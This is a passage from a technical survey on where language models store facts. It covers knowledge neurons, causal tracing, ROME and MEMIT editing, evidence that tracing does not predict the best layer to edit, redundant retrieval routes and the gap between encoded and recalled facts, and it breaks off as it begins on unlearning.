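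Here w̄ is the neuron's normal value on the prompt, and P′(αw̄) is the rate at which the probability of "Dublin" changes with the neuron's value at αw̄. In practice, they raised the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and averaged the rates. Evaluated exactly, the formula equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if someone switched this neuron off. Measuring the rate only at the normal value could miss an important neuron, because once a neuron has pushed "Dublin" close to certainty, raising it further has little effect.

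For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then discarded neurons that did not recur in at least 70% of the wordings, since those probably responded to phrasing, and moved that threshold up or down until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average was 4.13. The procedure more or less fixed this number in advance, so it doesn't measure how compactly a model stores a fact, although people often quote it as if it did.

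Changing the neurons' activations gives better evidence. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only because they were highly active had almost no effect. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Still, setting the neurons to zero left most of the probability in place, so other parts of the model must also support the answer.

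Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts through these neurons. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each neuron's value vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the plural words "these" and "those", and another for "this" and "that". By several measures, these grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts, and their neurons were in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several". But the model switched to preferring the ungrammatical form in at most 5.2% of cases.

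The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to ("scattered rioting" is fine). Niu and colleagues therefore argue that such neurons store patterns of which tokens occur together, which they do not count as knowledge. One layer could contain both grammar neurons and fact neurons, so finding the former does not rule out the latter. The small number of changed answers is a more serious problem for the theory. If a model gives the same answer without the neurons said to store it, knowing where those neurons are is of little use for controlling what the model says.

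### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues tested their theory with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes W, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, and treats it as a memory like the toy one in the previous section. The key is now the whole list of neuron values that enters W, and the value is the vector that comes out.

Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values, and suppose training has made WK as close to V as possible in squared error. The edit should make a new key k∗ return a new value v∗ while disturbing the old pairs as little as it can. Write the edited matrix as W′ = W + D. Since W already minimises the error on the old pairs, any change D raises the squared error by exactly ‖DK‖². The task is therefore

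minimise ‖DK‖² subject to Dk∗ = v∗ − Wk∗

With C = KKᵀ, the quantity to minimise is the trace of DCDᵀ. Introducing a vector of multipliers Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives DC = Λk∗ᵀ. Because C is symmetric, D = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, which is a rank-one matrix. Substituting this into the constraint determines Λ:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

In two dimensions, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the memory return v∗ = (0, 1) for the key k∗ = (1, 0). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

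| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), similar to it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit has stored the new fact and left the output for the key at right angles unchanged, but it has also changed the output for the similar key. ROME uses C to limit this damage. Suppose the layer's actual keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which gives C the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Then C⁻¹k∗ = (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so the edit no longer affects that key. It does change the output for (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), but the layer never uses that key. ROME moves the damage to inputs that the layer rarely receives. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so ROME cannot fully protect all of them. Meng and colleagues estimated C from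 a sample of Wikipedia text.

To get k∗, they averaged the neuron values at the subject's last token over 50 texts that put different random words before the subject. To get v∗, they used gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the layer's output. The search also penalised changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still treat the subject as the same kind of thing.

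CounterFact, the test set built for ROME, contains 21,919 false statements, with rephrasings and similar subjects. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL nearly always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer stayed ahead 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also stored the false statements, but the true answer then stayed ahead for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

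One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote about Curie's collaboration with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

The near-perfect score on the edited prompt is weak evidence about storage, because ROME searches for whatever vector produces the new answer. The results for rephrasings and similar subjects are stronger evidence, since the method could have failed there. Meng and colleagues also compared edits at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, near the peak of the causal traces, and they took this match as confirmation. But both the traces and the editing scores were averages over many facts, so the match doesn't show whether each fact is easiest to edit at the layer where its own trace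 peaks.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME is meant for one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. For a single layer, its change to the matrix is

D = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the gaps between the desired values and the layer's current outputs, and C₀ summarises the old keys. Researchers scale C₀ up to protect old facts more, or down to store new ones more accurately. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective, except that ROME requires the new value to be stored exactly and MEMIT allows an approximation. In the toy example with W = C₀ = identity, MEMIT's formula moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

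MEMIT makes up for this by editing several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. The method first finds the vector that would produce the new answer if present after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer contributes roughly the same amount, so none has to change much.

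The table combines results from the two papers on CounterFact. The unedited models score above zero in the first two columns because they sometimes assign a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one.

| Model and edits | New answer beats old | The same, rephrased | Similar subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, single ROME edits | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
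| GPT-J, 10,000 ROME edits in a row | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), unedited | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-NeoX, 10,000 MEMIT edits | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

GPT-J's performance starts to decline after about 32 ROME edits, and after 10,000 it is no better than chance on any of the three measures. MEMIT holds up far better, but it loses some accuracy on similar subjects.

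### Tracing does not find the best layer to edit

Tracing had guided the choice of layers for both methods. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its trace is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this one fact at a time.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the model's 28 layers, restoring the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the default, and separately at eight other layers from the first to the last. Their measure of success was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

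Rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

An edit that raises the new answer from 2% to 51%, for example, scores 0.5.

ROME changed many facts whose tracing effects were strongest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and both together for 94.8%.

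ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. With so many edits close to perfect, tracing had little variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. But these high scores cannot explain the whole result. When Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with rephrased prompts, where scores varied more for reasons other than the layer, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added only 2.4 points.

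Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. Their example fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the explained variation, over four methods |
|---|---|
| Insert a false answer ("Sweden") | 0.2 points |
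| Restore the answer the model gave to the corrupted prompt | 1.5 points |
| Erase the right answer ("Spain") | 0.3 points |
| Strengthen the right answer | 1.1 points |
| Produce the right answer from a corrupted prompt | 3.2 points |

The last goal has little practical use, but it most closely resembles causal tracing. Even for that goal, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using causal tracing to choose the layer. The result for erasing matters more, because people who want to delete a fact have the strongest reason to ask where it is stored.

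The finding held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts with traces concentrated in a few layers, where adding the tracing results raised the share of variation explained from 92.7% to 92.9%. The tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion weights, and Hase and colleagues caution that larger models may differ.

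Results from the two blank-filling models in the first section suggest that a better way of locating facts would not remove the mismatch. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that, in the model where restoring and editing disagreed, gradients and ablation pointed to the same layers as causal tracing. Edits worked across a much wider range of layers.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

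Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds where a model's activations carry a fact during recall. An edit only has to change the model's output, which it can do by overriding the stored fact from another layer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough push towards "Sweden" at layer 6 can outweigh the "Spain" that layers 16 to 20 supply. An edit could also erase "Spain" by adding its opposite, leaving the fact's original weights unchanged.

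Meng and colleagues partly predicted this when they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. But if that is true, a successful edit at one layer cannot show that the fact was stored there before the edit. Hase and colleagues find it a little puzzling that layers could be interchangeable, since swapping whole layers of a transformer usually seriously harms the model.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a very small network to show a more specific way for an edit to work in the wrong place. The network turns its input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third number carries x to the output. The first has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always zero.

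If we run the network on 3 and replace the part of h along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on 5, h changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 · 1 + 3 = 5. This is the output we would get by replacing the stored input, yet the third number still holds the original 3. The intervention used information from the disconnected first number to activate the dormant second one.

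The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. The researchers found single directions in feed-forward layers that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Replacing the layer's entire activation, which should have transferred any fact the layer held, did almost nothing. They also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to intervening along one such direction. Dormant routes probably exist in most feed-forward layers between where a model retrieves a fact and where it uses it, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers. Some ROME edits may well overwrite the original fact instead of taking a dormant route.

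There is evidence of the same problem with behaviours, not just facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a model with 7 billion weights and 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and steering those heads made the model more truthful. Steering 16 random heads the same way often had no noticeable effect, which looked like strong evidence that the selected heads were special. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective.

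A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored there until someone has tried equally good edits elsewhere. Wang and Veitch's comparison is a useful standard for other claims of this kind, since a crude edit can fail at a random location just because it is crude.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) criticizes causal tracing instead. In its experiments, tracing selected a larger share of the parts that extract the answer late in the model than of the earlier feed-forward layers that look the fact up. The paper argues that edits to the extraction parts are less robust because they leave the lookup intact. On this view, locating facts can still help with editing if researchers target the lookup layers. However, the comparison depends on the paper's own identification of those layers, and the Google DeepMind team in the previous section could not explain how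 lookup works.

### What else an edit changes

Editing a fact in a model often fails to change its answers to related questions. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but the edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They also edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of such questions, ROME successfully edited between 96% and 100% of the target facts, but did much worse when the prompt reversed the fact or used a synonym.

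The edit fails on reversals because ROME attaches the new value to a key computed from "Canada", and a prompt that starts with "Rome" produces a different key. Meng and colleagues had already noted that changing both directions takes two edits. Niu and colleagues see the failure as a reason to doubt that the layer stores knowledge at all. But we would also expect this failure from a memory that returns values for keys, so the result counts more against calling the contents "knowledge" than against the key-value account.

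Edited models also often fail on questions that combine the edited fact with another fact. One test described by Niu and colleagues changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, then asks for the city where he studied. The answer should change from Dublin to Boston. Edited models answered about 50% of such questions correctly, compared with about 90% of simple rephrasings.

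Edits can also damage unrelated facts. *COMPKE* (2025), which tests edited models on complex questions, cites seven earlier studies that document harm to unrelated facts or to reasoning. The toy memory shows how such harm can build up. When C is the identity, an edit shifts the output for another key in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Keys in GPT-J have 16,384 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically overlap by about 1/128, so one edit shifts an unrelated output by less than 1% of the edit's size. But if the shifts point in random directions, they add up to about √n/128 after n edits, or 8% after 100 edits and 35% after 2,000. This estimate is rough because C reduces the interference and real keys overlap more than random ones.

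*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) measured the damage from making edits one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about similar subjects got steadily worse as edits accumulated, and the models lost some of the facts inserted earlier. MEMIT lost a little over a third as many as ROME. A single MEMIT edit was also less likely to disable the model, but MEMIT did not store every new fact, whereas ROME did until the model broke down. The good results for 10,000 MEMIT edits in the table above came from inserting all the facts together. An organisation that corrects its model every week would be making edits one after another, which is less favourable.

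### Editing methods in 2025 and 2026

Despite these results, many newer methods still follow ROME's pattern of finding a layer, computing the output that would produce the new answer, and changing the weights to give that output. *Moir* (2026) uses causal tracing on six models to choose a block of adjacent layers to edit. It also constrains its edits because the weights in those layers do not store facts in isolation. To check for damage, it compares scores before and after editing on six general benchmarks covering school and university subjects, common sense, mathematics and programming. This is a broader check than asking about a few similar subjects.

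Other researchers rely less on tracing. For blank-filling models, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* chose where to edit by measuring how well edits worked at different tokens and layers. That takes more computation, but it avoids the assumption that Hase and colleagues found to be false. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a separate memory component, so the editor doesn't have to find the old fact among the feed-forward weights. The method only works on models that have such a component.

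Nearly all of this work concerns facts that fit into a triple. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) attributes this to convenience. Researchers don't yet know whether the same layers matter for other things models learn.

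## Why one fact turns up in several places

When researchers compare the neurons, weights and layers behind different questions about the same fact, they often find different ones, and sometimes several sets for a single question. A question can ask for the fact (France, capital, Paris) directly ("What is the capital of France?"), ask for it in reverse ("Which country has Paris as its capital?"), or need it as one step in a chain ("What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?"). There was already reason to doubt that all three draw on a single stored entry, because an edit that changes the direct answer often leaves the reverse answer unchanged.

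### Different wordings, different neurons

The smallest change is to reword the direct question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for a fact's knowledge neurons separately for each wording in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They measured the overlap like this:

Consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

Suppose three ways of asking about France lead to the neurons {a, b}, {b, c} and {d, e}. Only one of the five neurons, b, appears more than once, so the score is 0.2.

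Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its consistency score fell below a fixed threshold. Under all three search methods, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b were inconsistent. These shares depend on the threshold, but even the facts above it averaged only 0.16 to 0.25. Dai and colleagues would have missed most of this variation, because their procedure discarded neurons that did not recur across wordings.

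Low overlap could just mean that the search is noisy, so the researchers also tried erasing facts in LLaMA3-8b by setting the weights of one wording's neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Choosing neurons with high and steady scores across wordings was a better compromise. Erasure then scored 0.30 on the other wordings, and perplexity rose by only 9%. This suggests that the wordings do share some neurons, but a search based on one wording doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

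Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge neurons correspond to a particular question rather than to a fact, and that attention selects among them. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the neurons for the current wording became less active, while those for other wordings barely changed. Some of this would follow from the key-value account, since a new wording changes which keys match.

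### Different tasks, different weights

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, varied the task instead of the wording. Their tasks included open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, and true-or-false questions. They first predicted what should happen during training if two tasks use the same store of facts. Suppose a model can answer the open question about France at checkpoint 40 (a copy saved partway through training) and can handle multiple choice in general from checkpoint 50. With a shared store, it should pick "Paris" from a list by checkpoint 50.

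The test covered 230 facts on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and task, the fact did not appear on time. For the 32-billion-weight version, the figure was 50.3%.

Some of these failures may only reflect how hard each task is. Picking "Paris" from four options takes less knowledge than producing it, so a half-learned fact can pass one test and fail the other. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts that first appeared in a task where the model only has to recognise the answer carried over to most other tasks 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts that first appeared in a task where it has to produce the answer. But if the only differences were how well each fact was learned and how easy each task was, the log-probability of the right answer would be the sum of a fact term and a task term. In the finished 7B model,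 23% of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and task, which such a sum cannot produce.

To look for the weights themselves, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask for each fact and task. The mask selects a set of neurons and attention heads so as to minimise

Loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × size

The necessity term is small if switching the set off reduces the answer to chance. The sufficiency term is small if the set's saved activations restore the answer when placeholders replace "France" in the prompt. The specificity term penalises any effect on other facts in the same task, or on the same fact in other tasks. The researchers barred masks for the same fact from sharing components, but the masks hardly overlapped even without that rule.

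In OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set for a country's official language lowered accuracy on that set's own fact and task by 29% to 89%, and on anything else by at most 8%. Three other models, with 9 to 27 billion weights, showed a similar pattern. Chains like the Eiffel Tower question, where the target fact is the second step, were the easiest to disable without side effects. The study did not include reverse questions.

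Such a mask shows that one answer can fail while the others stay correct. As with Wang and Veitch's optimised edits, it is weaker evidence about storage. The set might contain parts that convert a shared fact into the format of one task. Elhelo and colleagues point out that a set need not hold the whole fact. They also distinguish their finding from simple redundancy, in which either of two copies could be used to answer any question.

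### The fact as a step in a chain

To answer the Eiffel Tower question without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to get from the tower to France before it can get from France to Paris, and the first step uses some of its layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that blocked attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking the lower layers reduced accuracy a lot, and blocking the top layers reduced it little. For two-step questions, blocking the lower layers had almost no effect. Training on a direct statement of a fact teaches the model to look it up in the lower layers, but a two-step question requires that lookup in higher layers.

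This could lead a model to store the link from France to Paris twice. But storing facts in the right order is not enough for a model to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained first-step facts into layers 0 to 12 and second-step facts into layers 12 to 24, and the model still could not combine invented facts.

Training on combined facts seems to matter more. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled single facts almost perfectly but did no better than chance on questions with two or three steps. Adding two-step material to pretraining raised accuracy on two-step questions to as high as 71% for the group it covered, but accuracy for a held-out group stayed at chance.

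### Several routes to one answer

A model can reach the answer by more than one route even when the direct question is worded only one way. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process the subject's vector. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

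For France, the researchers would first copy the vector at "France" from one layer into all the layers above it, so that those layers cannot change it. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "Paris" is the end of the route. They would then try to skip layers below that point by feeding the starting embedding of "France" straight into, say, layer 4, and giving the skipped layers the vectors from a prompt about Japan. If the model still answers "Paris", it did not need those layers. From the output of layer 4, they would again jump as far as they can, and repeat this until they reach the end of the route.

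On average, the route ended at layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen. Counting the embedding as a step, it averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen. Routes skipped at least one layer 33.1% of the time in LLaMA and 78.6% of the time in Qwen. Recalling one fact therefore takes several layers, which need not be adjacent.

The researchers then continued the search past the original end point and found another route for 80.1% of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These routes were longer and ended much deeper, at layers 13.9 and 18.1 on average. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one route also worked with the late part of the other.

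Because the search always takes the longest jump, it misses other combinations and probably undercounts the routes. It is less clear whether the model ever uses the deeper routes. Hochman and colleagues found them by intervening, and they acknowledge that the routes may be leftovers from training. The depth also depends on the intervention. When the skipped layers received an earlier vector for France instead of one for Japan, the deeper routes in LLaMA ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9, although their length hardly changed. To explain the mismatch between tracing and editing, the researchers suggest that an edit works if it changes any necessary step, even if that step doesn't hold the fact.

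### Grafting weights from one model into another

Experiments that replace vectors have trouble telling a layer that looks up a fact from one that passes it along. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this by leaving the vectors alone and swapping weights. They need two versions of a model, before and after it learns something new. Suppose we fine-tune a copy, meaning that we train it further, on the false statement that the capital of France is Lyon. The test then runs like this:

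1. For each token in the prompt, choose which weight matrices should come from the fine-tuned copy. All the others come from the original model.
2. Process the first token with its mixture of weights, and save the keys and values that later tokens will attend to.
3. Restore the original weights, insert the mixture chosen for the next token, and process that token. Repeat to the end of the prompt.
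4. Check whether "Lyon" is among the five most probable next tokens.

In symbols, matrix c at token t is

θ_c(t) = θ_c(original) if γ_c(t) = 0, and θ_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1

where γ records the choices from step 1. With the prompt "The capital of France is", we could use the new weights only at "France". If the model says "Lyon", the new weights added the answer to the country's vector, and the old weights were able to extract it. Or we could use the new weights only at "is". Success there would mean that the last token can look up "Lyon" from a vector for France that contains nothing about it.

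Nief and colleagues call these two pathways enrichment and recall. They tested both in four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights, with 1,000 invented facts about film casts and prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token gave nearly the same accuracy as the full fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost zero accuracy. For some models and prompts, one of the two places alone was enough.

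Enrichment matches the first step of the three-step account, which does not include the recall pathway. That pathway was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so earlier researchers may have missed it because they relied heavily on GPT-2 and Pythia.

Testing facts in reverse helped narrow the recall pathway to particular matrices. Models that learn "A starred with B" usually fail to learn "B starred with A". The researchers trained one copy of a model on a single order and another on both, then moved weights from the second copy into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving the output matrix of attention and the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model restored most of the missing answers. The copy trained on one order had already learned the actors and the type of sentence, but it needed further weight changes to learn the link in the other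 direction.

Results were similar when the new facts overwrote real casts. With twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, the two places together still nearly matched the fine-tuned model, but each pathway alone was weaker. These facts all came from fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may be stored differently.

### Stronger models keep subjects further apart

One large comparison seems to point the other way. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, examined 20 open models with questions about 525 Wikipedia subjects, such as people, places and events. For each subject they found the neurons whose activity differed most between ten questions about it and 50 questions about other things. They switched off the top 10% of neurons in every layer after the fifth, then the top 20%, and so on up to 50%, and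 averaged this score:

Specialisation = |accuracy on other subjects − accuracy on this subject| / accuracy before

If a model starts at 80% and afterwards gets 70% on other subjects and 50% on France, its specialisation score is 0.25. Across the 20 models, this score correlated with accuracy at 0.92. In the Qwen1.5 family, it rose from 0.019 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.184 at 14 billion. It also rose late in the training of one OLMo model, and was higher for popular subjects than for obscure ones.

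Some of that correlation comes from the formula. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. A model that starts at 30% can fall only to about 25%, which limits its score to roughly 0.17, while a model that starts at 80% could reach 0.69. But two of the Qwen models had the same 61% accuracy, and the larger one still scored higher (0.044 against 0.019).

Hong and colleagues also looked for a causal effect by fine-tuning on ten subjects. Training only the most active value vectors raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 60% to 67%. Training all of them gave 63%, and training a random set gave 58%. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and the results vary widely.

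The table shows how different the objects of these studies are.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One fact in several wordings | Mostly different neurons |
| Elhelo and colleagues | One fact in several tasks | Separable sets of neurons and heads |
| Hochman and colleagues | Layers that can answer one prompt | Usually more than one route |
| Nief and colleagues | Tokens where new weights matter | The subject, the last token, or both |
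| Hong and colleagues | One subject with other subjects | More separation in stronger models |

On this view, most of the apparent conflict disappears. In a model with 32 layers of 16,384 neurons each, even the smallest mask used by Hong and colleagues would cover about 44,000 neurons. All the model's information about France could be concentrated in those neurons, including several copies of the fact that Paris is the capital.

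Hong and colleagues associate strength with concentration, but of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested, the newest and strongest had the least consistent neurons. Hong and colleagues average over ten questions, which favours neurons that the questions share, while Chen and colleagues count the neurons that differ. Three models are also too few to establish a trend. Running both measurements on the same models would help resolve the disagreement.

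### Stored but not recalled

If access depends on the question, a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research paper, tried to tell the two cases apart in 13 models, including commercial ones whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked each question eight times. With g(q) as the share of correct answers to question q, leaving out unclear ones, their definitions are:

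Encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that quote the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact

Known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four of two direct and two reverse questions

If a model completes a passage about France with "Paris" yet cannot name the country whose capital is Paris, it has encoded the fact but does not know it. In the paper's example, a model may state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

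Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason before answering. Increasing model size mainly helped models store more facts. The share of facts not encoded was 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two prompts, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the rest, it would meet the first standard 99% of the time and the second only 66% of the time, even though the prompts were equally difficult. Real answers about one fact tend to succeed or fail together, which makes this effect smaller but does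 not remove it.

Comparisons under a single rule are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from little-read pages and 84.6% of those from popular ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. Yet in multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. For these facts, some reverse link must exist, such as one from Paris back to France, even if the model cannot use it to produce the answer.

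*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) analyses a simplified model that first learns facts from text and then learns to answer questions. The question training need not repeat every fact, but it has to cover enough of the forms in which the text expressed them. Otherwise, the model can store facts in its weights that no question retrieves.

Reasoning before answering often helps a model recall such facts. Of the facts they did not recall directly, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded ones and 5% to 20% of the others. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) give two explanations in *Thinking to recall*. The extra tokens allow more computation, and the related facts that the model writes down make the right answer easier to recall. For instance, a model asked the reverse question could write "The capital of France is Paris" and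 read the answer from that sentence.

Elhelo and colleagues used masks to switch off sets of weights in Gemma-2-9B, then asked it which country a landmark is in. When they switched off the set for that task, accuracy fell by between 20% and 72% on direct answers, but by only between 12% and 30% on answers with written reasoning. When they instead switched off the most damaging set from another task, accuracy fell by at most 8% on direct answers and by between 11% and 31% on answers with reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to draw on weights that serve other tasks, although a longer answer also gives any damage more chances to cause an error.

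A model can recall a fact without being able to use it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support new inferences, from inert ones, which a model can only repeat. In eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights, how well a linear map could read a fact from the activations was a better predictor than recall of whether the model could use it.

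### What "where the fact is stored" can still mean

Where a fact appears to be stored depends on the question and the test. To be testable, a claim such as "The fact is in layer 4" must specify a prompt, a token and an intervention, as in "The model can answer this prompt with only these five layers working on the word 'France'." Even a claim that passes its test describes only one sufficient route to the answer, and there may be others.

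Only so much of this can be plain copying. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, storing every fact twice would take 4 bits per weight, more than the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured. A model trained to capacity therefore has little room for duplicates, and its routes to a fact probably share many of their parts, as the interchangeable halves that Hochman and colleagues found suggest. A large model with spare capacity could hold more copies of the facts it sees most often, such as the capital of France.

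Editing one effective route to a fact may be enough to correct an answer, but deleting the fact requires blocking every route, and none of these searches finds them all.

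## Removing knowledge, and training a model so that it can be removed

Deletion is the strictest test of a claim about where a model stores a fact. If a researcher has found all the weights that hold (France, capital, Paris), removing them should leave nothing for a different question or further training to recover. It should also not change what the model knows about Japan.

### How unlearning works

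Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds some knowledge. The alternative is to take the unwanted text out of the training data and train again, which costs about as much as making the model did. Unlearning methods usually start from two collections of text, a forget set to remove and a retain set to keep. A simple method called gradient difference trains the model further to minimise

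Loss = −Loss(forget) + α · Loss(retain)

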